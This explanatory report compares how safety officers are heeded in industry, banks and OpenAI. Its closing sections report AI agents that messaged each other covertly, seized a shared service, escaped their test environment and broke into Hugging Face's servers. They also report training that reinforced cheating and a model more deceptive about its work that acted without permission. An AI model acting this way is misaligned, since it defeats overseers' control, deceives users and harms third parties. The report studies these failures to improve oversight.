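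These cases show how a unit can make a dangerous decision without independent review. They are weaker evidence that centralisation would have prevented the accidents. The researchers chose a highly decentralised company, looked for examples of the effects of decentralisation, and had no centralised company for comparison. One of them had also proposed the hypothesis. The facility that handled its pumps well had the same structure as the one that handled them badly. The faulty bolting procedure came from a central technical department, so a central mistake had spread to several units.

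### How safety officers persuade managers

Most safety officers in industry lack intervention rights comparable to BP's, and researchers have studied how they get managers to listen. The Safety and Health Innovation Network's *Role of Occupational Health and Safety (OHS) Professionals* (2026) reviews this research, including two Australian studies led by Madigan.

In the first, published in 2021, Madigan, Johnstone and colleagues used the critical-incident method, asking safety professionals to describe particular occasions when they had tried to influence managers above them. The most common tactic was rational persuasion, often a detailed business case or research evidence. If that failed, participants typically cited company policy or the law, which the researchers call legitimating. Participants thought that preparation, good relationships with senior managers and a reputation as a trusted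 source helped them. They said the obstacles included their lack of formal authority, conservative company cultures and managers who understood little about safety.

The 2022 follow-up was quantitative and included managers as well as safety professionals. Both groups rated legitimating low, though safety professionals still used it widely. Managers considered rational persuasion the most effective tactic and personal appeals among the least effective. Both groups believed that technical knowledge, interpersonal skill, work experience and familiarity with the organisation helped safety professionals exert influence. They also thought that managers with a command-and-control style provoked harder tactics, such as pressure.

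These ratings may understate how well legitimating works, because people tend to use it after persuasion has failed. Safety officers might, for example, persuade managers to accept 60 of 100 proposals, then cite the law for the other 40 and get 10 of those accepted. Legitimating would have a success rate of only 25%, compared with 60% for persuasion, even though it worked on ten proposals for which persuasion had failed. Managers also have an obvious reason to say that good arguments influence them more than pressure does.

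Safety staff also exert influence less openly. Daudigeos (2013) studied a large French construction company where safety professionals adapted their arguments to the audience, appealing to cost with one manager and to the law or morality with another. They built friendships with people in key posts, which got them into discussions of purchasing and design that they would otherwise have missed. They also controlled the flow of information about incidents. These tactics may be effective, but they make it hard to measure how often safety advice is heeded, since a manager may adopt a safety officer's idea without knowing where it came from. A safety officer who controls the information that reaches executives could also mislead them.

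The Safety and Health Innovation Network also describes research on how safety staff spend their time, which suggests that managers often keep them away from important decisions. In Quebec, Brun and Loiselle (2002) observed that managers regularly asked safety staff for advice on specific technical matters but rarely on strategic ones, such as which machinery to buy. Wu (2011) found that safety professionals in Taiwan mainly coordinated training, information and emergency procedures, and least often acted as experts. Woods had warned about managers keeping safety staff busy with counting; in this research they are busy mostly with compliance, which some safety professionals think distracts them from the hazards.

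Nearly all of these findings rely on people's accounts of themselves and their colleagues. A safety professional may remember a successful argument and forget that the manager was going to agree anyway. Even an accurate account shows only that a decision changed, and the change may not have prevented any harm. Industrial safety research has few studies like those that compare the rank and pay of banks' risk executives with their banks' results.

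### Reporting lines and accident rates

Hinze (2002) compared accident rates on US construction projects. The average rate was higher where the safety professional reported to the site manager than where they reported to a senior safety manager or someone at head office. Hopkins's hypothesis predicts this result. The Safety and Health Innovation Network cites no other such comparison for construction.

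The difference may have other causes. A company with a senior safety manager is probably larger and may have better equipment, stricter clients and more money for training. Some companies may put a full-time safety officer under the site manager because the project is dangerous. The accidents were also mostly injuries to individual workers, whereas Hopkins was concerned with explosions and blowouts. A company can improve personal safety without improving process safety, so a structure that reduces falls might do little to prevent a blowout.

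RMIT University in Melbourne is comparing the same two arrangements. RMIT's *The role of the health and safety professional in the construction industry* describes one in which the safety professional is a full-time member of the project team and reports to its manager. In the other, the adviser supports project leaders from outside the team and reports to a more senior safety professional. The researchers want to know how each arrangement affects advisers' influence and health and safety results. These questions were still open in March 2026, and the literature review found very little evidence in construction that either arrangement was better.

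The choice is between involvement and independence, as it was for the nuclear plants. A safety officer who works for the project manager can end up protecting the manager by producing paperwork to prove that the project complied with the rules. The team may treat an outside adviser's advice as an afterthought. Under BP's arrangement, the safety officer works at the site but reports to a boss elsewhere, a combination that neither of the RMIT options offers.

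### Authority or personal credibility

Hopkins thinks influence comes mainly from position, but the safety professionals in these studies disagree. Those whom Provan and colleagues interviewed in the Australian energy sector in 2018 considered relationships more important than authority, and interpersonal skills more important than technical ones. They could cite legal duties to force a manager to act, but believed that doing so damaged the relationship and reduced their influence later. Hale (1995) similarly wrote that when safety officers act as controllers, they start blaming people and managers become evasive.

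But people who have no authority have to rely on relationships, and may value them more for that reason. Interviews with them can't show what they would achieve if they could also stop a job. The participants in Madigan's first study did see their lack of authority as a handicap. Personal credibility is also of little use to someone who is kept out of the meetings where management makes decisions. In a French survey by Garrigou and Peissel-Cottenaz (2008), 44% of safety professionals said they were excluded from management committee meetings, and only 2.5% felt at ease negotiating with management.

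Monteiro and colleagues accept that expertise can make up for a weak position. The more prestige head-office specialists have, the more they influence decisions at the sites, whatever the company's formal structure. A company could therefore strengthen its safety function just by choosing better people, as the management scholar Jay Galbraith has suggested. In the laboratory experiments, people likewise gave more weight to advisers they took for experts. The objection is that this influence lasts only while managers choose to listen, and they are least likely to listen when the advice is expensive to follow.

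Giving safety specialists authority also carries risks, which depend on who holds it. In Australia, Provan and Pryor (2019) found that people could rise from safety coordinator to safety director whatever their education, and that few had taken up voluntary certification. A company that gave all its safety specialists the right to stop work would be giving it to some who can't tell a serious hazard from a trivial one. Site managers might also start to treat safety as somebody else's job, which is why Pryor and colleagues, who helped to write an international framework for the profession, avoided the title "safety manager".

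The offshore bolting case supports both sides. The corporate expert had no authority over the units, yet got an expensive job stopped with a technical argument. But the expert was there only because two executives had asked for bad news. The units' own safety managers, who worked for the people responsible for the schedule, had let the procedure pass without question.

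## Chief risk officers in banks

Industrial companies seldom publish what they pay a safety officer or who that person reports to, so nobody can compare large numbers of these officers. Listed American banks disclose some of this information about their chief risk officers, the executives who oversee the risks the whole bank takes. The hazards in banking are financial, such as loans that borrowers may not repay, but a chief risk officer's position is much like that of other safety officers. Outside assessors now look for a chief risk officer at AI developers too.

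Studying banks also avoids the problem that serious accidents are rare. Share prices measure a bank's performance daily, and the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008 hit American banks all at about the same time. Researchers could look up how each bank had treated its risk officer before the crisis and compare the banks' losses.

### Rank, pay and bad days

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 US bank holding companies, which are parent companies of banks. These were the listed firms among the 100 largest, and they held 78% of the American banking system's assets in 2007. For each year from 1994 to 2009, the researchers combined six facts about each company into a risk management index:

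- whether it had a chief risk officer or an equivalent
- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether that person was among its five highest-paid executives
- the officer's pay, without shares and options, as a fraction of the chief executive's total pay
- whether the board's risk committee had an independent director with experience in banking or finance
- whether that committee met more often than the average for all the companies

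The researchers set the weights using principal component analysis, a statistical method, so that the index captured as much as possible of what the six have in common. This meant they didn't have to judge which of the six mattered most.

The pay figure is weaker than it looks because companies had to disclose pay only for their top five earners, and the risk officer was among them in only about a fifth of the annual records. In the other cases, Ellul and Yerramilli assumed that the officer earned slightly less than the fifth-highest earner. If a company had no risk officer, they used the finance chief's pay where they could. They argue that these estimates make an effect harder to find, because the officer's real pay was probably lower.

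The paper's main measure of danger is tail risk, the average fall in a company's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year, or about a dozen days. The average fall on those days was 4.7%.

Banks with a higher index in 2005 and 2006 had fewer bad loans, higher profits and lower tail risk during the crisis. An increase of one standard deviation in the index, a typical difference between banks, was associated with 10.6% lower tail risk and 89% higher profitability, though very low average profits in those years inflate the second figure. Ellul and Yerramilli warn against applying the crisis figures to normal times.

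Over the whole period from 1995 to 2010, the same increase was associated with 5.4% lower tail risk in comparisons between banks, and 13.2% lower in comparisons of each bank with itself in other years. A 13.2% reduction would turn a fall of 4.7% on a bad day into one of about 4.1%.

This pattern does not appear in the raw data for the full period, where the index and tail risk are almost uncorrelated. Large banks tended to have both stronger risk functions and riskier shares, so the result depends on how well the statistical analysis separates the effect of the risk function from that of bank size.

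### Cautious banks and strong risk officers

A cautious bank might both avoid dangerous loans and pay its risk officer well, even if the officer has no effect. Ellul and Yerramilli found some evidence for this possibility. Banks whose shares fell hardest in the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker risk functions over the following decade, and did not strengthen them more than other banks did.

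Comparing each bank with itself over time removes the influence of any permanent trait, including a cautious culture. But attitudes can change, and after a bad year a board might cut the bank's risks and promote its risk officer at the same time.

To deal with this, the researchers used the fact that banks generally strengthened their risk functions between 1998 and 2000. For each bank, they calculated the average increase in the index among other banks of similar size and used it to predict the bank's own index in later years. Banks with a higher predicted index also had lower tail risk. One bank's change of attitude could hardly have caused the increase at its peers, so this is better evidence that the risk function itself matters. The method would still mislead if banks of similar size shared something else that affected their later risk, such as the new lines of business that a 1999 law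 opened to them. Another test that controlled for each bank's tail risk in the two previous years gave the same result.

Ellul and Yerramilli conclude that changing attitudes to risk can't fully explain the relationship. They believe that strong risk functions restrain bankers and that banks also change their risk functions and their risk-taking together, but they say these effects are very difficult to separate.

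The officer's own contribution is even harder to isolate. When the researchers replaced the index with separate measures of the officer's relative pay and the quality of the board's risk committee, higher profits in the crisis were associated mainly with the officer's pay, while lower tail risk and fewer bad loans were associated mainly with the committee's quality. Over the full period, higher relative pay was associated with lower tail risk when they compared different banks, but neither measure had a significant effect when they compared each bank with itself over time. The evidence is therefore most convincing for the index as a whole, and a bank that only raised its risk officer's salary might gain nothing.

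A 2009 study of mortgage lenders by Keys and colleagues, which Ellul and Yerramilli cite, offers more direct support for the officer's importance. Lenders whose risk managers received a larger share of the top executives' pay had lower default rates on the mortgages they issued.

### Reporting to the board or the chief executive

The index does not include the officer's reporting line, which Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) examined directly in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*. The 372 US banks in their sample lost an average of 38% of their share value between July 2007 and December 2008. About one in eight had its chief risk officer on the executive board, and these banks' shares did no better than the others'.

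Aebi and colleagues could establish reporting lines for 85 mostly larger banks. The chief risk officer reported directly to the board of directors at seven of them and to the chief executive at six. After allowing for size, capital and other characteristics, they estimated that share returns were 24 percentage points higher than at banks with neither arrangement when the officer reported to the board, and 28 points lower when the officer reported to the chief executive.

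Their explanation is much like Hopkins's for industry: a chief executive who wants growth may neglect the risk officer's concerns.

However, the estimate depends on 13 banks. If one of the seven had returned 70 points less, the group's average would have dropped by 10 points. The main calculation also used 16 explanatory variables for only 85 banks, so chance could have had a large effect on the result. The result held with other measures of performance, but that doesn't make up for the small number of banks.

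All six officers who reported to the chief executive sat on the executive board, as did five of the seven who reported to the directors. Most of the 13 therefore had similar formal rank but different bosses, which suggests that the boss mattered more than rank, although the sample is too small to establish this.

Aebi and colleagues also found that having a dedicated risk committee was associated with returns 31 points lower, while each meeting the committee held in a year was associated with returns about 5 points higher. On these estimates, a bank with a committee did better than one without only if the committee met at least seven times a year, and the average was about four.

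In the full sample, banks with a larger share of directors from banking and insurance did worse in the crisis. Ellul and Yerramilli, by contrast, treated financial experience on the risk committee as a strength. The two studies measured different groups of directors, but people who know a risky business well may also be more comfortable with its risks.

Aebi and colleagues recommend that the chief executive and chief risk officer be at the same level, ideally both reporting to the board. The Dodd-Frank Act, passed in 2010 in response to the financial crisis, led to a compromise for large US banks. According to *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Function on Bank Risk*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, the chief risk officer should report directly to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. The officer can then reach the committee without going through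 the chief executive. But the working paper also points out that a bank might comply with the law while regarding the requirement as a nuisance.

### Risk officers who favoured risk

In *The Hazards of Expert Control*, Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017) examined the derivatives held by the 157 largest US banks between 1995 and 2010. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or whether a company repays its debts. Banks with a chief risk officer were substantially more likely to use the riskiest types, according to the University of Toronto, where Pernell worked. These included credit derivatives and privately negotiated swaps and options, which can leave a bank with a partner that can't pay or a contract it can't exit at a fair price. The same banks were no more likely to use older, safer types, such as futures.

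Pernell and colleagues trace this partly to how risk managers had come to see their job. Risk managers became important in the turbulent 1980s but lost influence in the boom of the 1990s, when fewer bankers feared a catastrophe. To show that they were still useful, they stopped presenting themselves mainly as people who reduced risk and offered instead to increase profits, aiming to maximise "risk-adjusted returns" (profit relative to the risk taken). After a series of scandals, new laws and regulations in the early 2000s encouraged banks to show that they took risk seriously, and many banks promoted these risk managers to chief risk officer.

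This aim can lead an officer to support more risk. Suppose a bank earns $10 million a year on its loans, and its models put the worst plausible loss at $100 million. A new derivative would earn another $6 million a year and, according to the models, add $40 million to the worst loss. Profit per dollar at risk would rise from 10% to 11.4%, so an officer who wants the highest ratio approves the deal, although the bank could lose 40% more. If the models are wrong and the derivative could add $80 million to the worst loss, the ratio is only 8.9%, and the deal makes the bank worse off even by the officer's own standard. Such mistakes are most likely with new products that have little history to test the models against.

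Pernell and colleagues also suggest that once a bank had a chief risk officer, managers on the trading desks policed their own behaviour less because they assumed somebody else was dealing with risk. They see this as an organisational version of what psychologists call "moral licensing", people's tendency to behave worse after doing something good. Safety professionals in industry worry that site managers react the same way to having a safety officer. If this explanation is right, appointing a safety officer can do harm even when the person's advice is good.

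These findings deserve considerable weight because the sample was more than twice the size of Ellul and Yerramilli's and the pattern appeared only in the riskier derivatives. But a bank that planned to trade more derivatives had a good reason to hire a chief risk officer first. Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with larger derivatives businesses had a higher index the following year, though this disappeared when they compared each bank with itself over time. The explanation about traders' behaviour is also hard to confirm, because a bank's holdings don't show what its traders were thinking.

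The studies also measured different outcomes, since Pernell and colleagues looked at which derivatives banks held, while Ellul and Yerramilli looked mainly at how far share prices fell. A bank could hold more derivatives and still lose less, if it used them well or had safer loans. Ellul and Yerramilli's 2010 working paper reported that banks with strong risk functions traded fewer derivatives during the crisis, which would have contradicted Pernell and colleagues more directly. The final version adjusted more fully for the largest banks, and after that adjustment it found no significant difference in derivatives trading or in holdings of risky mortgage securities.

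A powerful risk officer does not necessarily make a bank safer, because the effect also depends on what the officer is trying to achieve. In Pernell and colleagues' study, banks had made many of the risk officers executives, and these officers used their influence to support the derivatives.

Research on how risk officers see their work is consistent with this. *Risk Management at Crunch Time* distinguishes banks where the risk staff wanted to be an expert voice in important decisions from banks where they wanted to build risk measures into how the bank judged performance. Mikes, of Harvard Business School, describes a related split between risk departments devoted to measurement and sceptical ones that gave top managers alternative scenarios and expert opinions on emerging risks. A sceptical department would be less likely to trust the $40 million figure in the example.

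The board can also decide in advance how much risk the bank will accept, which bankers call its risk appetite. Such a limit gives the risk officer something to enforce other than a ratio. *Risk governance*, a later study of US bank holding companies, found that such board-level practices were closely associated with performance and tail risk, and that banks that adopted them performed significantly better. However, Pernell does not know why many Canadian banks, which also appointed chief risk officers before the crisis, had far less trouble with derivatives. Their officers may have had different aims, or their superiors may have controlled them better.

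### HBOS and Silicon Valley Bank

Paul Moore was head of group regulatory risk at HBOS, a large British bank. He reported to the chief financial officer and monitored whether the bank's executives followed the regulator's rules, according to *Crosby resigns from FSA following HBOS allegations*. Moore later told a parliamentary committee that he had warned the board to slow down, and that the job had felt like being "a man in a rowing boat trying to slow down an oil tanker", quoted in StrategicRISK's *A senior risk officer warned that the bank was moving too fast*.

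Moore says that the chief executive, James Crosby, fired him in November 2004 after he gave the board research describing the bank's business model as fundamentally flawed. Crosby told the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards that a routine restructuring had made the post redundant, according to The Herald's *HBOS whistleblower hits back Crosby claims*. The journalist Ian Fraser reported Moore's reply that this was impossible because the regulator required banks to have someone in that role.

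The accounting firm KPMG investigated in 2005 and found that Moore had not lost his post for being "excessively robust" in doing his job, according to Compliance Monitor's *Right man for the job*. Press accounts differ on whether the bank or the regulator commissioned the investigation, which makes its independence harder to judge. But the regulator had known of weaknesses in HBOS's risk management since late 2002, and in December 2004, a month after Moore says he was fired, it found that the risk staff still lacked the necessary influence over the business.

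In October 2008 the government had to put billions of pounds into HBOS, and Lloyds TSB then took it over. The commission estimated that losses in the corporate, international and treasury divisions would have made HBOS insolvent, according to UK Parliament's *Failure of HBOS linked to “colossal failure of senior management”* (2013). These losses support Moore's general warning about the bank's pace, but they don't prove that following his advice would have saved HBOS, because his job was regulatory compliance, and the board could have restrained its sales staff and still made the corporate loans that later went bad.

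Like Albright in the Air Force, Moore got a hearing at the top, but his complaint was about the strategy of the chief executive who could remove him rather than a squadron's practice. Moore told the commission that executives responsible for growth have a conflict of interest when risk staff bring them concerns, according to City A.M.'s *HBOS risk boss says lessons of failure have not been learned*. Requiring the board's consent to his dismissal would have protected him only if the directors had been willing to oppose Crosby.

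Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023, had no chief risk officer for much of 2022, according to the Federal Reserve's April 2023 review of the failure. The previous officer gave up the role in April 2022, and the bank did not fill it until around the end of the year. During those months, interest rates rose quickly and the bank's long-term securities lost much of their value. When customers learned of the losses, they rushed to withdraw their deposits.

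The vacancy alone can't explain the failure, because the bank had bought most of those securities in 2020 and 2021, when it had a chief risk officer. An officer in post in 2022 could still have argued for selling some of them or insuring against further rate rises, though this would have meant admitting a loss or giving up income. Instead, in April 2022 the bank changed an assumption in its model, which made its interest-rate risk look smaller. According to the Federal Reserve, the bank had little justification for the change.

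## OpenAI's safety leaders and whom they report to

OpenAI has no single equivalent of a bank's chief risk officer. The head of safety systems runs teams that build and test safeguards. The head of Preparedness works on the most severe risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. A committee of senior staff, the Safety Advisory Group, judges whether a new model is safe enough to release. All of them advise the chief executive or a delegate, who makes the decision.

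### From recommendation to decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the rules for risks that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Before a release, the advisory group reads reports on what the model can do and how well the planned safeguards work. It can recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones. The recommendation then goes to the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates, who may approve or reject it and accepts whatever risk remains.

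Leadership can also decide without the group, which under the rules has no ability to "filibuster". The group therefore can't delay a release by withholding its opinion, so its position is slightly weaker than mandatory consultation. The framework also commits the group to recommendations that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. This reasonably addresses Woods's complaint that safety staff cause delay without helping, but it could also encourage members to soften their advice before anyone asks them to.

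Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and may reappoint them. It also appoints the chair, who makes the final decision on what the group recommends, and it expects the role to rotate. Short terms bring in people who haven't got used to the company's habits, but a member who wants another year needs the approval of the person whose plans they assess. NASA's technical authorities, by contrast, get their posts and pay from outside the programme they check. The group's members are leaders with other jobs at OpenAI, so they would still have an income if they lost the seat, but those jobs also depend on the company's leadership.

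OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary. The decision-making rules don't require leadership to record why it rejected a recommendation. Without that record, outsiders would find it hard to distinguish advice that leadership openly overruled from advice it ignored.

The Safety and Security Committee, a board committee, sits above leadership. Under the 2025 framework, it can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. The committee's position became stronger in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured as a for-profit company controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed this on conditions, which Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of advocates critical of the restructuring, has reviewed one by one. The committee belongs to the foundation's board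 and can require the company to reduce a risk, if necessary by halting a release. On safety and security matters, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

That comes close to an approval right. But the contract that defines it isn't public, so outsiders don't know which decisions count as "safety and security". The committee's independence also has limits. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board, but in September 2026 the foundation's other nine directors also sat on the company's board. The members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation had staff to help them oversee the company. A committee without staff depends mostly on the company for information. Woods saw the same weakness in safety chiefs who are independent but poorly informed.

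### Newer documents and an old framework

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with Californian and European law. Under it, the company records why it considers a model's remaining risks acceptable, drawing on the advisory group's recommendations "as available and appropriate". The advisory group, the heads of safety systems and Preparedness, and several other executives may propose changes to the document. The legal department oversees the changes, and the board committee sees the important ones. These provisions do not give the two safety heads a say over particular releases, for which the document refers to the 2025 rules.

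When OpenAI (2026) announced the newer framework, it said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. Not For Private Gain describes the newer framework as a watered-down version of the older one. The newer framework applies mainly to models the company has released, and it leaves out the advisory group's responsibility for deciding whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. The difference matters because California can fine OpenAI for breaking the newer framework, while the fuller promises in the Preparedness Framework are voluntary.

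The top category in OpenAI's older framework, "Critical", is for capabilities that could create a new kind of severe threat. If a model reaches that level, OpenAI is supposed to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model got that far, but it had not done so by August 2026, when it determined that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have Critical hacking ability.

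OpenAI paused much of the work on Astra but let some training and testing continue under stricter security. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August and described its safeguards for Astra a few days later. Not For Private Gain argues that the company was improvising safeguards it should already have specified. The framework required a halt, and a partial pause may not have met that requirement. A fixed rule like this should help safety officers because they don't have to win an argument about each model, but it helps less if managers decide what the rule means only once it applies.

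That month OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, much of which dated from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that nobody should continue a frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded for success, without structured safety documentation. The company was still working on a framework to turn this into rules.

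The most recent account is OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026). A model now has to pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. The first review closes a gap, because a model can do harm before anybody proposes to release it. But the resulting decisions "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the board committee, so it is unclear whether the group must see every case. As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not seem to have replaced its Preparedness Framework, so the formal chain still rests on a document older than the company's present structure.

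### Three heads of Preparedness

OpenAI created the Preparedness team in October 2023 under Aleksander Madry, a professor of machine learning at MIT. In July 2024 it moved Madry to research on reasoning, and Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who had led AI work at Facebook, took over. Candela moved to other work in 2025. OpenAI advertised the job of head of Preparedness that December, and in February 2026 it hired Dylan Scandinaro from its competitor Anthropic.

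All three heads of Preparedness had worked in AI, so OpenAI seems to have looked for credible practitioners. But it appointed all three within about 28 months, with a gap before the third, a much faster turnover than at Naval Reactors. A new head needs time to learn which managers take advice and which test results to distrust. The framework's decision-making rules also don't mention the post. They give the advisory group its tasks "in partnership with the safety organization leader", but they don't guarantee the head of Preparedness a seat on the group or a meeting with Altman. The head may have had both in practice, but only at Altman's discretion.

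Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, announced in July 2026 that he was leaving, and OpenAI moved its safety teams under a vice president of research and safety. Not For Private Gain points out that the announcement came days before OpenAI's models broke into another company's computers. But the decisions that led to the break-in began while Heidecke was still in his post, and there is no public evidence that he left because of them. OpenAI also kept the post of head of safety systems, which Saachi Jain held by late September.

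OpenAI was reported in August to have dissolved its Preparedness team, but this is disputed. If the report were true, little would change formally, because the powers in the framework belong to the advisory group. But the group's advice can only be as good as the evaluations it reads. If the people who carry them out now work for managers who are trying to get a model finished, that advice could weaken without any change to the rules. Settling the dispute would require knowing who now tests models for dangerous capabilities and who appraises those people, and OpenAI doesn't publish an organisation chart that shows this.

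### Inside research or alongside it

OpenAI argues that integrating safety with research gives safety staff an earlier and more direct role in decisions. This argument is particularly strong for AI companies, because a model acquires much of its behaviour during training. Safety staff who first see a model once it is finished can delay its release or add safeguards around it, but it may be too late to change how it learned to behave.

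The July incident provides some support. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible for the incident. During that run, attempts to cheat by probing hidden files and network settings became more common, and training then reinforced that behaviour. OpenAI measured the trend only afterwards. A safety researcher working on the run might have noticed it in time to change the rewards. A release reviewer would never have seen the model, because OpenAI didn't intend to release it.

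The argument for a separate reporting line is the same one the Columbia investigators made about the shuttle programme and Hopkins made about BP. A vice president responsible for both research and safety has to balance them, and can do so before anyone outside the department hears of a disagreement. Suppose a safety researcher wants to stop a training run that is already late. If the vice president says no, the proposal may never reach the advisory group, and the vice president may also influence the researcher's next appraisal.

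Not For Private Gain argues for more separation at the top of OpenAI. It says the board committee needs its own staff, and the foundation needs an independent chief executive and another director who doesn't sit on the company's board. It also raises concerns about testimony from Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and the foundation is a "grantmaking organization". Taylor was answering a question about whether the foundation employed safety researchers, so the remark may mean less than the critics think. It is still an odd description of the foundation, because the foundation's committee can halt a release.

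Integration helps safety staff discover a hazard early, and a separate reporting line helps them once dealing with it would require the company to give something up. OpenAI could have both if it copied the arrangement BP adopted after the Macondo blowout. Safety researchers would work on the training runs, but someone outside research would appraise their performance and could take their objections to the board committee. As far as is publicly known, OpenAI has chosen integration, and most of its independent oversight comes from a part-time committee several levels above the work.

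### Two delays, two pauses and a cancelled model

The best evidence that the committee has used its powers is Kolter's testimony in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. According to Not For Private Gain, which quotes the trial transcript, Kolter said that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models" and that its requests for more data had delayed other models. Kolter also said there had been no pushback.

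This is sworn testimony about decisions that changed, and few of the other organisations discussed so far can offer evidence as direct. It leaves out which models the committee delayed, for how long and why. A three-day delay to finish a test would be much less impressive than a two-month delay while a competitor took customers. Managers may not have pushed back because they accept the committee's authority, or because it has asked only for things they didn't mind giving. It would also be useful to know what the advisory group had recommended in those two cases. If the group had wanted a delay and leadership had refused, the committee upheld the group's advice, but if the group had recommended release, the committee caught something that the company's own advisers had missed.

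Later in 2026 OpenAI twice stopped training. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that in August the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, while it made its research systems more secure. Its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI said the stricter standards had caused significant costs and delays. Expanded monitoring alone added an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

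The second pause began after a research model in training got limited internet access through a faulty network setting on 20 September. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

Both pauses were expensive, which shows that the company was willing to put safety ahead of its schedule on those occasions, but it is less clear that it was heeding advice. The pauses followed serious failures, one of them notorious, when almost any management would have been cautious and the engineers needed time for repairs anyway. It isn't publicly known who proposed either pause or whether anybody argued against it. As Woods noted of NASA, caution after an accident tends to fade, so a pause in a year without such failures would be better evidence that the company heeds safety advice.

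OpenAI's decision in late September not to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra is a clearer case. The company dropped the release because of concerns its researchers raised during internal testing, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Jain told the newspaper that the model was worse than its predecessor in two respects: it was more deceptive about what it had and hadn't done, and it carried on with tasks without asking the user's permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

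In this case safety staff found a problem, a senior safety officer explained it publicly and the company gave up a product. The loss was moderate, because GPT-6 Astra had come out less than a month earlier and remained on sale, and OpenAI hoped to use the same base model for later versions. A model that misleads its users is also a poor product, and Altman described the cancellation as a normal product decision. But Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was ahead, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to release something. A harder test would be a model that customers loved and only the safety staff wanted to hold back.

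### The alert on 27 June

The break-in happened while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The company ran them as agents, programs that work through a task step by step with software tools, in environments that were meant to be isolated, with some of the usual safeguards off. Agents found a way to leave each other messages through a shared software service, and then to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, about 700 agents took part in breaking into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to look for help with their test questions.

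Staff had seen warning signs for weeks. OpenAI's technical report on the incident makes it possible to follow what they knew and did:

| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | The leaders who handled the July response did not grasp the significance |
| 27 June | A security alert, which responders traced to a hacking evaluation | On-call staff advised that stopping it "was not required" |
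| 5 July | The shared service had crashed, and responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it | The company rebuilt the service and resumed hacking evaluations on 7 July |
| 19 July | Another alert, about unusual use of credentials | Responders began stopping the evaluation that day and linked it to Hugging Face the next |

In the June decision, the on-call staff advised continuing the run, although they had the alert, had traced it to the right evaluation and knew that agents were using the service as a message board and as a way into the network. No manager is known to have overruled them. The advice was wrong, but if the people running the evaluation followed it, they heeded it by the usual definition.

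Stopping the evaluation would have done little harm. If a breach of another company would do 200 times as much harm as an interruption, it would be worth stopping whenever the chance of a breach was above 1 in 200, or 0.5%. With agents already communicating in ways nobody had intended, it would have been hard to be confident that the chance was lower than that. The judgement may still have seemed reasonable that day, because in a test of hacking ability, scanning a network could look like part of the test. But the responders needed to rule out a problem, and they probably asked only whether something was clearly wrong.

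The information failure was at least as serious. One team had seen the message board in May and the June responders had too, but in early July the leaders in charge of detecting and responding to incidents were unaware of it. They treated the crash as a security flaw in one piece of software, fixed the flaw and restarted the tests. The agents were back on the internet on 8 July. Similarly, before the loss of Challenger, NASA's safety staff had the O-ring data in their own files but never put it together.

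Stronger institutional backing would therefore have done little on 27 June. Even with protected tenure and a veto, the advisory group could not have acted on the alert unless somebody told it. Woods's requirement that a safety organisation be informed was the one that was not met. OpenAI accepts that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings contributed, and says some of the signals should have led to an earlier response.

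As a remedy, the company now expects responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This reverses the burden of proof from the Starliner meetings. The rule will cause some unnecessary pauses, but they should cause little delay if most of them are short. The company is also writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve its restart.

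The September incident was an early test. Monitoring software flagged the model's internet access within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. When OpenAI replayed the July activity through its new monitoring system, the system raised an alert more than 30 hours before the agents' breach of Hugging Face. The replay is weaker evidence than the September result because OpenAI had already studied the July incident closely when it improved its monitors.

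Somebody may still have overruled safety advice earlier. Before July, OpenAI already had software that read models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct. It used this software on many training runs but not on the hacking evaluations. If a safety officer had asked for that coverage and a manager had refused because of the cost, the incident would partly be a case of unheeded advice. There is no public evidence of such a request, and it is unknown whether the team that noticed the message board in May recommended anything. Not For Private Gain quotes one employee's admission that "related incidents have been happening for a while", but this doesn't show that anyone had asked managers to act.

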